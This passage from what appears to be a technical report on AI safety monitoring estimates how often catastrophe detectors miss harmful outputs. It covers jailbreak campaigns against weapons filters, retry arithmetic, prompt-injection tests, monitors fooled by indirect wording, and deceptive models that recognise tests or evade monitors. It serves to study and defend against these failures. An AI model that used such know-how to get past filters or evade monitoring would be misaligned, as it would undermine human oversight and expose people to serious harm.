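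Suppose a deceptive model mistakes a test for real use in one in a million tests, acts catastrophically in one in 1,000 of those cases, and has a 10% chance of being flagged when it does. The flag rate is then 10^-6 × 10^-3 × 0.1 = 10^-10. As with any detector used in training, C exposes the model only if it can detect what the model does and its false-flag rate is below 10^-10. The test inputs must also include situations in which the model would act catastrophically.

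The developers also need a method that can detect a rate of 10^-10, and importance sampling may be badly suited to this. Steering a model away from refusal makes it help users with harmful requests, but there is no obvious reason why it should make a deceptive model carry out its own plans more often. If it does not, the unsafe version will act on those plans as rarely as the original.

That is why the Center wants estimates based on a model's internal structure. It concedes that estimating such probabilities accurately is computationally infeasible in general, but it hopes trained models are an exception, because training them was feasible. If training gave a model the tendency to cause harm, a procedure that takes about as much computation as training might track how that tendency arose and include it in the estimate. No one has yet built such a procedure for a trained language model.

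### The assumed distribution of inputs

Every estimate also depends on D, the distribution of prompts it covers. Small changes in wording can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about belittling people, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3, more than eight orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the same request differently.

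Estimates for many wordings can be more accurate. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. The test was easy because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both.

Forecasts get much worse when evaluation prompts differ systematically from those in deployment. In the password experiment, the squared error more than quadrupled when Schwarzer and Niekum drew their evaluation prompts from only the mildest kind of attack and tried to forecast the others. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes. So even if developers show that their test prompts closely resemble real traffic, the rarest failures in the two may still differ.

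Developers can also widen D. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding random noise to ordinary prompts, or defining D by a red team's whole process for writing prompts. An estimate on the wider distribution can still limit the failure rate on real traffic. If real traffic makes up half of D, its failure rate is at most twice the rate on D, and if it makes up 1%, its failure rate is at most 100 times the rate on D. To show that π is below 10^-9 with the 1% mixture, developers would need an estimate below 10^-11 on D. This limit applies only to traffic like that in the sample, and a deceptive model may fail only in response to a trigger that developers cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

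Jones and colleagues suggest repeating their forecast during deployment on the prompts users are currently sending. The highest elicitation probability so far would then track how close the model is to a serious failure, and the forecast would include new kinds of prompt as they appeared. This works well for gradual changes in how people use a model. It gives much less warning of an attacker who invents a new trick, because the first prompt that uses it may also be the first to succeed.

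## Adversarial tests and planted catastrophes

Developers find almost no catastrophic outputs in real traffic, so they measure a detector's recall on cases they make themselves. They write harmful requests, insert harmful steps into records of an agent's work, or pay people to attack the system. The recall they measure depends on these cases as well as on the detector.

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) had to plant errors far milder than catastrophes. They wanted examples of computer-using agents straying from the user's task with no attacker involved, but harmful examples occurred too sporadically to collect in large numbers. So for each ordinary run, they had a language model choose an unintended goal, such as deleting a file, from 13 templates. They then inserted the actions that achieve this goal at a point where an agent might plausibly go astray, and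 checked every result by hand.

Language models often write the cases too. Pramod and colleagues took seeds from existing benchmarks and had the model Gemma 4 write everything else in their transcripts. Because Gemma also served as a monitor, they repeated the evaluation with other models to check whether the results depended on one model doing both jobs.

Anthropic tested the first version of its weapons filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of the prompts worked on Claude alone and 4.4% worked on Claude with the filters. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is 1.3 nines. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit their filters to a limited set of cases, and recommend having people regularly attack the filters as well.

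### The campaign against the weapons filters

The best documented campaign of this kind tested *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the two-stage successor to those filters. The first stage is a probe, a small calculation on Claude's internal activity, which escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. There, a classifier built from the model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together. The final score for an escalated exchange gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The system refuses 0.05% of live traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the first version.

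Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $35,000. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight. They ran campaigns against four designs.

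| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system uncovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but the table is weaker evidence for ranking the designs than it seems. If the final system were as vulnerable as the rebuilt first version, we would expect 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of one or none. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage design without a probe, that chance would be 48%. The rules also changed for the last two designs. Anthropic replaced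 four of the questions and showed testers the old ones with their grading lists, which probably made the attacks more efficient.

The new design explains only a small part of the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38%, because the rebuilt first version refused only 0.073% of live traffic.

### What 198,000 attempts can show

Treating the 198,000 attempts as independent trials does not give a valid upper bound on the filters' miss rate. If all of them had failed, the rule of three would give a bound of 3/198,000, or 1.5 × 10^-5. With the one success, the bound would be 2.4 × 10^-5. Either figure would put the filters close to the five nines of the running example.

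One reason is that the calculation divides attacks by messages. Some messages may not test recall on a catastrophic output, because the tester sent them only to learn how the filters react or because Claude would have refused them anyway. The discovery was a method that worked on most of the questions. Anyone who has such a method can use it again, so the miss rate against them may be close to one.

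The attempts also depend on one another, because testers adapt. A tester who gets a partial answer will send many variations of the same message, and after repeated failures will try something else. Under Kaur's rule for adaptive testing, each campaign would therefore count as a single trial. Counting each tester as a trial is less strict, and Anthropic's earlier tests allow a rough check of that approach.

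In the first of those tests, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of the first version, and none found a universal jailbreak. Counting each person as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that such a tester succeeds. Anthropic then opened a public demonstration of the filters with different questions. Of the 339 participants who got past at least one question, four got detailed answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged one of the four attacks to be universal. The success rate among the 339 is 1.2% if all four count and 0.3% if only the universal attack does, both within the bound.

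But even if each attacker has only a 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 comparable attackers succeeds is 95%. All four successes in the demonstration came on the sixth and seventh days, so Anthropic would have reported no failures if it had stopped after five days.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the week, whereas in deployment it could investigate users who kept triggering them.

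Hours of effort are a more informative unit than messages. One discovery in 1,736 hours is about one a month for ten people working full time. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one discovery, and it assumes attackers are no better than the testers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the campaign's testers found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, but that experts outside the reward programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

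Government testers have also found weaknesses that others missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how a universal jailbreak these testers found led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of patching the one weakness. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A campaign's result thus reflects the skills and tools of the people who took part, and both improve over time.

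### What counts as getting through

The definition of success can change the result as much as the choice of testers. When Anthropic announced the first campaign, the software developer Willison (2025) objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. This objection is decisive for a catastrophe detector, because one complete recipe for one weapon is a catastrophic output, but an attack that obtained five such recipes out of eight would not have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

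Anthropic chose to count universal jailbreaks because an attack that works on every question lets an attacker avoid solving each step of a project separately. The half-detail standard is also cautious, since an answer with half the details may be useless in a laboratory. The count of universal jailbreaks therefore measures something important, but it cannot be converted into a miss rate per output.

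The same ambiguity affected the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic said testing had found no universal jailbreaks, and the news site CyberScoop noted that the company did not specify whether testers had found partial ones. Within days, a hacker claimed to have broken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company denied this was a real jailbreak, and the two could both be right because they had no agreed definition of the term.

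Sometimes a failure comes from several outputs together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that outside testers spent 74 hours trying to obtain working software exploits. They never got one from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they succeeded by also using a second, less capable model. Anthropic's policy permitted each request to Fable 5.1. A detector that labels outputs one at a time could label every one correctly and still not prevent the harm.

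### How retries turn a small miss rate into a likely success

Suppose an attacker can try as often as they like, and each attempt to produce a catastrophic output has the same independent chance m of getting past the detector. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

| Miss rate (m) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
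| 10^-2 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | nearly 100% |
| 10^-3 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10^-5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

An attacker has an even chance of getting past a detector with miss rate m after about 0.69/m attempts, which is 69 attempts for a detector with two nines and 69,000 for one with five. An attacker who made 198,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of getting past a detector that met the running example's requirement.

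Retries also raise the number of nines required, because each blocked attempt is another catastrophic output the detector must catch. One attacker who makes 100,000 attempts in a year raises Nπ from 1,000 to 101,000. The detector would then need seven nines to keep the expected number of misses at 0.01.

Unlike attackers, users and models that cause catastrophes by accident don't keep trying until one gets through, or choose the cases the detector handles worst. If all 1,000 catastrophic outputs in the running example are accidents, an average miss rate of 10^-5 means 0.01 expected misses a year, or one a century. But if one of the 1,000 comes from somebody with a method that always evades the detector, the expected number rises to about 1.01 a year. An average miss rate over representative cases is therefore a sensible target for accidents, but for attacks developers also need to know how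 hard it is to find such a method.

Test data show that the simple formula overstates the risk from repeated attacks on a single fixed target. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read. The tests measure how often the whole system obeys the instruction, not how often a detector misses, but the arithmetic of retries is the same. Against Claude Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with 15. The formula predicts 3.9% for ten attempts and 5.8% for 15.

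The gap widens with more attempts. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of all attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken 99.6% of them, but it broke only 27 of the 40 (67.5%). Some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard, so most of the extra attempts went into scenarios that the attacker had already broken or had little chance of breaking.

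*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Averaged over requests, the chance of at least one success in k attempts becomes

1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. A fit to the two results for Opus 5 gives α ≈ 0.42 and β ≈ 15, and it predicts that 1,000 attempts per scenario would break about 83% of them.

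This correction is reassuring only if the attacker must keep using the same request. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attempts on average. If every request has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who repeats one 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If one request in 100 always gets through and the others never do, 99% of requests will fail however often they are repeated, but an attacker who tries 100 different requests will probably find one that works.

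Extra safeguards can also look more effective when measured by attempt than by target. When Anthropic added probes for injected instructions, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 fell by 85%, from 2.68% to 0.39%, but the number of scenarios broken fell by only 59%, from 27 to 11.

Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93% without the probes and 18.21% with them, and it broke all 40 scenarios either way. With the probes on, changing the attacker took the system from 2.4 nines to 0.7. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than reality, because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and faced no penalty for failing. Even so, an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence.

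Failed attempts do have consequences in real use, and this is the defender's main advantage. A detector with a miss rate of 10^-5 flags about 100,000 attempts for every one that succeeds. If the operator closes an account after ten flags, each account has only about a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the attacker needs about 6,900 accounts for an even chance. But false flags mean this rule can also close the accounts of legitimate users such as biologists, whose ordinary work keeps triggering the filters.

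It may therefore be more useful to state robustness as a price. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably make each of four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. That price would deter a curious teenager but would be a minor expense for an organisation planning a mass attack.

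### Whether planted cases are as hard as real ones

Recall on planted cases equals recall on real catastrophes only if both are equally hard to detect. In statistical terms, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping a planted case for a real one wouldn't change the chance of a flag. Otherwise, a detector could catch 300,000 planted catastrophes in a row and still miss half of the real ones.

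In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found a common way for the condition to fail. Benchmarks count every harmful request a monitor catches, including those the protected model would have refused anyway. Refused requests never lead to a harmful output, so only recall on the requests the model answers matters for safety.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and worded each in three ways, from blunt to indirect, without changing what it asked for. The model, Gemma 4 31B, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. When indirect wording changed a refusal into an answer, two automatic graders both judged an answer harmful in nearly nine out of ten cases. All the monitors had a false-positive rate of 1%.

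| Monitor | Flagged, blunt wording | Flagged, indirect wording | Flagged, indirect and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3Guard would appear to have two nines if tested on the blunt requests, but it had only about an eighth of a nine on the indirect requests that Gemma answered. This seems to be because the model and its monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. When Karne left the text alone but changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity the way blunter wording would, Qwen3Guard flagged all of the answered requests instead of 26%. Three monitors that read Gemma's own internal activity had the same weakness, and combining monitors while keeping the total false-positive rate the same hardly helped.

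These monitors read only the request. A catastrophe detector reads the output, which may be plainly harmful however politely the user asked for it, so its gap could be smaller. Training Qwen3Guard on all three wordings, along with harmless requests worded the same three ways, also closed part of the gap, raising its recall on answered requests from 24% to 89%. But Karne first had to know which difference between the cases mattered, and developers cannot train against one that nobody has noticed.

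Planted cases can be harder than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark from the related field of data pipeline faults, compared faults injected by researchers with ten that occurred naturally. The two sets had no type of fault in common. The best of three AI models found the cause of 43% of the injected faults and 70% of the natural ones. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, though with only three models this could easily be luck. Planted cases may therefore be good enough for choosing between detectors even when they give inaccurate estimates of every detector's recall.

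Laboratory results also hold only if the detector is running properly. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can let harmful outputs through even if the classifier is perfect. If catastrophes are spread evenly over the year, a detector that must catch 99.999% of them (five nines) can be down for only about five minutes a year, even if it makes no mistakes while running.

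### Leaving out whole kinds of harm

Developers can get some idea of how a detector handles unfamiliar catastrophes by removing one kind of harm from the training data, training the detector on the rest, and measuring its recall on the kind they removed. Repeating this for each kind shows how much recall usually drops on something new.

Developers usually set aside a random part of each dataset for testing, so the detector has already trained on similar cases from the same source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) instead left out one whole dataset at a time from a collection of 18 covering harmful requests and several kinds of attack. Compared with this test, the usual split severely overestimated how well classifiers work.

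In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), two classifiers had recall about 12 percentage points lower on a newly added rule about harm than on the rules they had trained on. Suppose a catastrophe detector catches every familiar kind of catastrophe but misses 12% of unfamiliar ones. It would reach five nines only if unfamiliar kinds made up at most one catastrophe in 12,000. If they made up one in 100, the detector would have 2.9 nines.

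The same paper tested whether a deployed system could notice a new kind of harm and adapt to it. The researchers added ten unfamiliar families of harm to simulated traffic, ten times each. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, and an update passed its checks in 79, but recall on held-out cases improved in only 44 of those 79. When the alarm was raised, attacks made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. In the running example, one output in a billion is catastrophic, so no comparable change in traffic would appear.

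False alarms are much easier to control under such changes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that every monitor it tested kept its false-alarm rate within the chosen limit on two collections of harmful conversations. But the share of harmful conversations they caught varied widely, depending on whether the underlying safety model had been trained for that task.

The drop measured by leaving out categories is best read as a minimum. Somebody has already thought of all the held-out categories, so they probably resemble the remaining ones more than a truly new catastrophe would.

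### When the model recognises a test

A deceptive model's outputs are the hardest to plant, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Its rate of catastrophic outputs in testing will then be a hundredth of its rate in use, and developers who rely on the tests will build a detector with two nines too few.

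Tests with planted misbehavior can also overstate recall. Developers often instruct a model to misbehave to produce test cases for the detector. A model that treats the exercise as a test may misbehave clumsily, without the concealment that a model intending harm would use. The detector would then score well on outputs that share only their subject with the dangerous ones.

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, and found that it sometimes detects that it is in a test without mentioning it in its output. In some tests, it was also better than earlier models at completing a hidden side task without being detected, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic found little sign that the model deliberately underperforms, but Anthropic's internal tests had missed several recent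 incidents of bad behaviour that outside evaluators noticed.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. They cannot confirm from the model's behaviour alone that this has worked, because a model that recognises the test and hides that recognition will act just like a harmless one.

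## Estimating misses from live traffic

Developers who measure recall on catastrophes in live traffic need not worry that planted cases are easier or harder to detect than real ones. But they first have to find the catastrophes their detector missed among a trillion unlabelled outputs.

### Reading a random sample

The direct method is to draw unflagged outputs at random, have people read them, and count the missed catastrophes. In the running example, a detector that just meets its target misses one catastrophe in every 10^14 outputs (πm = 10^-9 × 10^-5). By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this requires reading about 3 × 10^14 outputs without finding a miss. That is 300 years of total traffic, and reading it at 1.8 minutes per output would take more than 1,000 hours for every person on Earth.

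One year's traffic is too small to show that a detector has five nines, even if people read all of it. If they found no missed catastrophes among the 10^12 outputs, the expected number of misses could still be as high as three a year. With 1,000 catastrophes a year, that is a miss rate of 0.3%, or 2.5 nines.

Developers could settle for a limit on how many catastrophes the detector missed last year. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, work out the cost of such a limit for any filter that picks a few items from a large collection. If the filter left out N₀ items, people must read a random sample of

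n = N₀(1 − 0.05^(1/k))

of them without finding a miss to be 95% confident that it missed fewer than k. The table applies this to the running example, assuming that developers somehow know there were 1,000 catastrophes.

| Misses ruled out (k or more) | Recall demonstrated | Clean readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 950 billion |
| 10 | above 99% | 260 billion |
| 100 | above 90% | 30 billion |
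| 500 | above 50% | 6 billion |

A team that reads 1,000 outputs a day would need about 16,000 years for the last row.

A cleverer audit cannot do much better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that an audit must read at least 0.9 × N₀/k unflagged outputs on average, or 9 billion for k = 100, if it is to pass a flawless detector at least 95% of the time and pass one with k misses at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the auditors choose each output based on what they have already read and also label every flagged output. To prove this, they suppose that k catastrophes are hidden at random among the unflagged outputs. An audit that reads too few outputs will probably include none of the catastrophes, so it will reach the same verdict as if they were not there.

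The theorem covers audits that must be valid no matter where the misses are. Auditors can manage with fewer readings only if they have some idea where the misses are likely to be.

### Reading more where the score is high

Developers can use the detector's own score to choose which unflagged outputs to read, because an output that fell just short of a flag is more likely to be catastrophic than one with a very low score. In stratified sampling, they divide the unflagged outputs into groups, or strata, by score and read a larger share of the high-scoring strata. They correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they read 8% of a stratum, each miss found there counts as 1/0.08 = 12.5 misses.

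Suppose a detector misses 100 catastrophes a year, and 90 of them are among the million highest-scoring unflagged outputs. The developers can read 100,000 outputs.

| Score | Unflagged outputs | Missed catastrophes | Readings | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 million | 90 | 80,000 | 7.2 | 12.5 |
| Medium | 1 billion | 9 | 10,000 | 0.00009 | 100,000 |
| Low | about 10^12 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 100 million |

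The readers will typically find about seven misses, all in the top stratum, so the developers will estimate a total of about 90, close to the true total of 100. A plain random sample would need 72 billion readings to find about seven misses.

But if the readers found the one miss in the bottom stratum, the estimate would jump to 100 million. The method is right on average only because of this tiny chance of an enormous overestimate. In practice, the estimate would almost always be about 90, even if a blind spot had put another 1,000 catastrophes in the bottom stratum. The upper confidence bound better reflects the developers' uncertainty. After 10,000 clean readings, the bottom stratum could still contain 300 million misses.

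The weights also magnify the readers' mistakes. If readers wrongly call one harmless output in 10,000 catastrophic, they will produce an average of one false find in the bottom stratum, again adding 100 million misses to the estimate. Experts would have to check every find before anyone used the estimate.

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that the chance of selecting an item is proportional to

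views × (score^γ + ε).

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and the small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. In production, with γ = 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

Raising γ too far can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. But at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

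Pinterest's gain is far smaller than the 720,000-fold reduction in the example, which assumes that 90% of the misses score in the top millionth of unflagged traffic. A 6- to 11-fold gain would reduce the 72 billion readings only to between 6.5 and 12 billion. A detector for much rarer outputs could gain more, but only if its misses scored near the top of unflagged traffic.

Developers can also learn where to look as they go. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, start from the problem that a random sample needs about

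R(1 − R)/(w²π)

labels to estimate a recall R with a standard error of w. For a recall of 90% and an error of five percentage points, that is 36 billion labels at π = 10^-9. Their method labels outputs in small batches and uses each batch to decide where to sample next. It matched or beat the alternatives in all but one of seven tests, but it cannot learn from a kind of miss that no batch has contained.

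### The elusion test

Lawyers already use random samples to look for missed items. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and it usually finds them with search terms or a classifier because it has too many documents to read. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set, which is the documents that weren't selected. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.

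A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how this rate can be misread. Deal Genius had handed over 54 emails after a new search. It then sampled 2,397 documents from the null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. In the 2023 ruling *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro, the court-appointed official, multiplied this rate by the 662,502 documents in the null set and got about 530 missed documents, ten times as many as the search had produced. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

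Deal Genius then ran one more search term and got 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro called the low elusion rate potentially misleading and ordered a further search. Parties sometimes agree to stop searching once the rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. In this case, a 2% rate would have allowed 13,000 missed documents.

The elusion rate is low whenever relevant items are rare, no matter how bad the search is. In the running example, a detector that never flagged anything would have an elusion rate of one in a billion. Grossman and Cormack (2020) conclude in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that elusion by itself "conveys no useful information". They compare a small sample to asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably all of them would say no, which would show only that fewer than 57,000 Canadians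 were diagnosed that day.

Their alternative estimates how many relevant documents the search process selected and how many it missed. Reviewers read 400 documents that the process selected for production, 400 that earlier reviewers rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded. The documents are in shuffled order, because reviewers who know where a document came from judge it differently. A detector's developers could also shuffle the outputs they review, since their readers may otherwise assume that an unflagged output is harmless.

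If a sample of 1,600 excluded documents contains nothing relevant, then at most 0.23% of the excluded pile is relevant, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful in a lawsuit, where relevant documents are fairly common and a recall of around 70% may be acceptable. For a trillion outputs, the same bound would allow up to 2.3 billion missed catastrophes.

### Why labels on flagged outputs overstate recall

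Reviewers find catastrophes much more often in flagged outputs than in unflagged ones, so most labels will come from flagged outputs. This creates verification bias, a problem familiar from medical screening. Patients usually have a biopsy only if their scan is abnormal, so most of the cancers that the scan missed never enter the records.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But if the other patients have the disease at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, then about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans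 and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have it, and the scan's recall is 67/117, or 57%.

Undiscovered misses make a detector's recall look better than it is. Suppose that people confirm 900 true flags in a year and learn of ten missed catastrophes from users or the news. Recall computed from these cases is 900/910, or 98.9%. If only a tenth of misses come to light, there were actually 100, and recall is 90%. If people label only the flags, they record no misses, and recall appears to be 100%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels on flagged items alone put no useful limit on the number of misses, because those labels would be the same if every unflagged item were catastrophic.

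The correction for verification bias becomes unstable when there are few known misses. In the example with 500 patients, the corrected recall is 77% with two missed cases instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

The instability is extreme for catastrophes. If people confirm 900 true flags and find no catastrophes in 100,000 random unflagged outputs, the corrected recall is 100%. Finding one would lower it to 0.009%, because each sampled output represents ten million unflagged outputs.

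The correction also assumes that only the test result affected who had a biopsy. Developers who investigate outputs because a user complained or an account looked suspicious break this assumption unless they record how likely each output was to be chosen.

Experienced people make the same mistake when they judge recall informally. In a 1985 experiment described by Grossman and Cormack, lawyers and paralegals searched a collection until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Since 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, their searches would have seemed to be working well.

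### Counting misses with a second detector

A second detector can find some of the first one's misses without anyone reading a random sample. The overlap between what the two detectors catch also gives an estimate of how many catastrophes both missed. Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

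Suppose that detector A finds 40 true catastrophes and detector B finds 50 in the same traffic, with 25 in common. A found half of B's 50. If B's cases are typical, A also found half of all catastrophes, so there are 80. In general, the estimate is

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 40 × 50/25 = 80.

The two detectors found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different catastrophes, which leaves 15 that both missed.

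*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for this formula. The sources must be independent, their records must match up correctly, every case must be equally likely to appear in a given source, and the population must stay the same. Developers can meet the last condition by running both detectors on the same traffic. They also have to confirm every flag. If ten of the 25 flags that only B raised were false, the estimate should have been 40 × 40/25 = 64 instead of 80.

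The condition that all cases be equally easy to find is the least plausible one for catastrophes. Suppose there are 100 catastrophes, half of them easy to find and half hard. Each detector catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and their misses are otherwise independent. Each detector then finds 50 catastrophes, and 41 of these are found by both. Together they find 59, and the formula gives a total of 61, which suggests that they missed only two when they actually missed 41.

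A money-laundering detection benchmark with known answers shows an error of this kind. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares a language model with conventional classifiers on 1,251 illicit transfers. Both methods caught 652 of the same transfers, the classifiers alone caught another 59, and the language model alone caught another 410. Both missed the remaining 130, but capture-recapture would estimate only 37 from the other three counts. The language model was a poor detector that also flagged most of the legitimate transfers. Even so, the two very different methods overlapped enough to make the estimate less than a third of the true number.

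The estimate can also be too high if the detectors catch different kinds of catastrophe, because they then have few cases in common. Two detectors alone are not enough to tell which error is present. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking the dependence between two requires a third.

Epidemiologists sometimes accept that the estimate will be too low and use it as a minimum. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* did this for whooping cough, because doctors are less likely to test for and report mild cases. Developers can do the same. An estimate of 15 joint misses is good evidence that a pair of detectors falls far short of five nines. An estimate of zero would be weak evidence that the pair reaches five nines, because the calculation leaves out the kinds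 of catastrophe that neither detector can catch.

Even two independent detectors could not establish five nines quickly. If B found 500 of the year's 1,000 catastrophes and A had flagged all 500, the upper bound on A's miss rate would be 0.6%, or 2.2 nines.

### Recall relative to a reference detector

Developers often compare a detector with a slower one that uses more compute. Relative recall is the share of the reference detector's true finds that the detector also catches. Let q be the reference's own recall, a the relative recall, and b the detector's recall on the cases that the reference misses. True recall is then

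qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose a detector catches 94% of the catastrophes the reference catches (a = 0.94) and 20% of those the reference misses. If the reference catches 90% of all catastrophes, the detector's true recall is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 86.6%. If the reference caught only half of them, true recall would be 57%, although relative recall would still be 94%.

Medical librarians use relative recall to test search filters for clinical trials. In *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006) collected 1,456 trials in the MEDLINE database from 105 published reviews. Three versions of a filter retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of them. Counting the reviews' trials that were not in MEDLINE would have lowered the best figure from 98% to about 70%.

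These reviews had all used some form of the filter in their own searches, so the filter had helped find the trials later used to test it. They had also searched other databases, which reduces the problem. The problem would be worse for developers if they applied their reference check only to outputs that the detector had already scored as suspicious. Sampson and colleagues warn that a system's relative recall can be high even when its actual recall is close to zero.

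A reference must miss about as few catastrophes as the requirement it tests allows. Even if the detector catches everything the reference does, its miss rate is still (1 − q)(1 − b), where q is the share of catastrophes the reference catches and b is the share of the reference's misses that the detector catches. With b = 20%, five nines would require the reference to miss at most about one catastrophe in 80,000, and nobody knows how to show that a reference is that good either.

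### Near misses and milder harms

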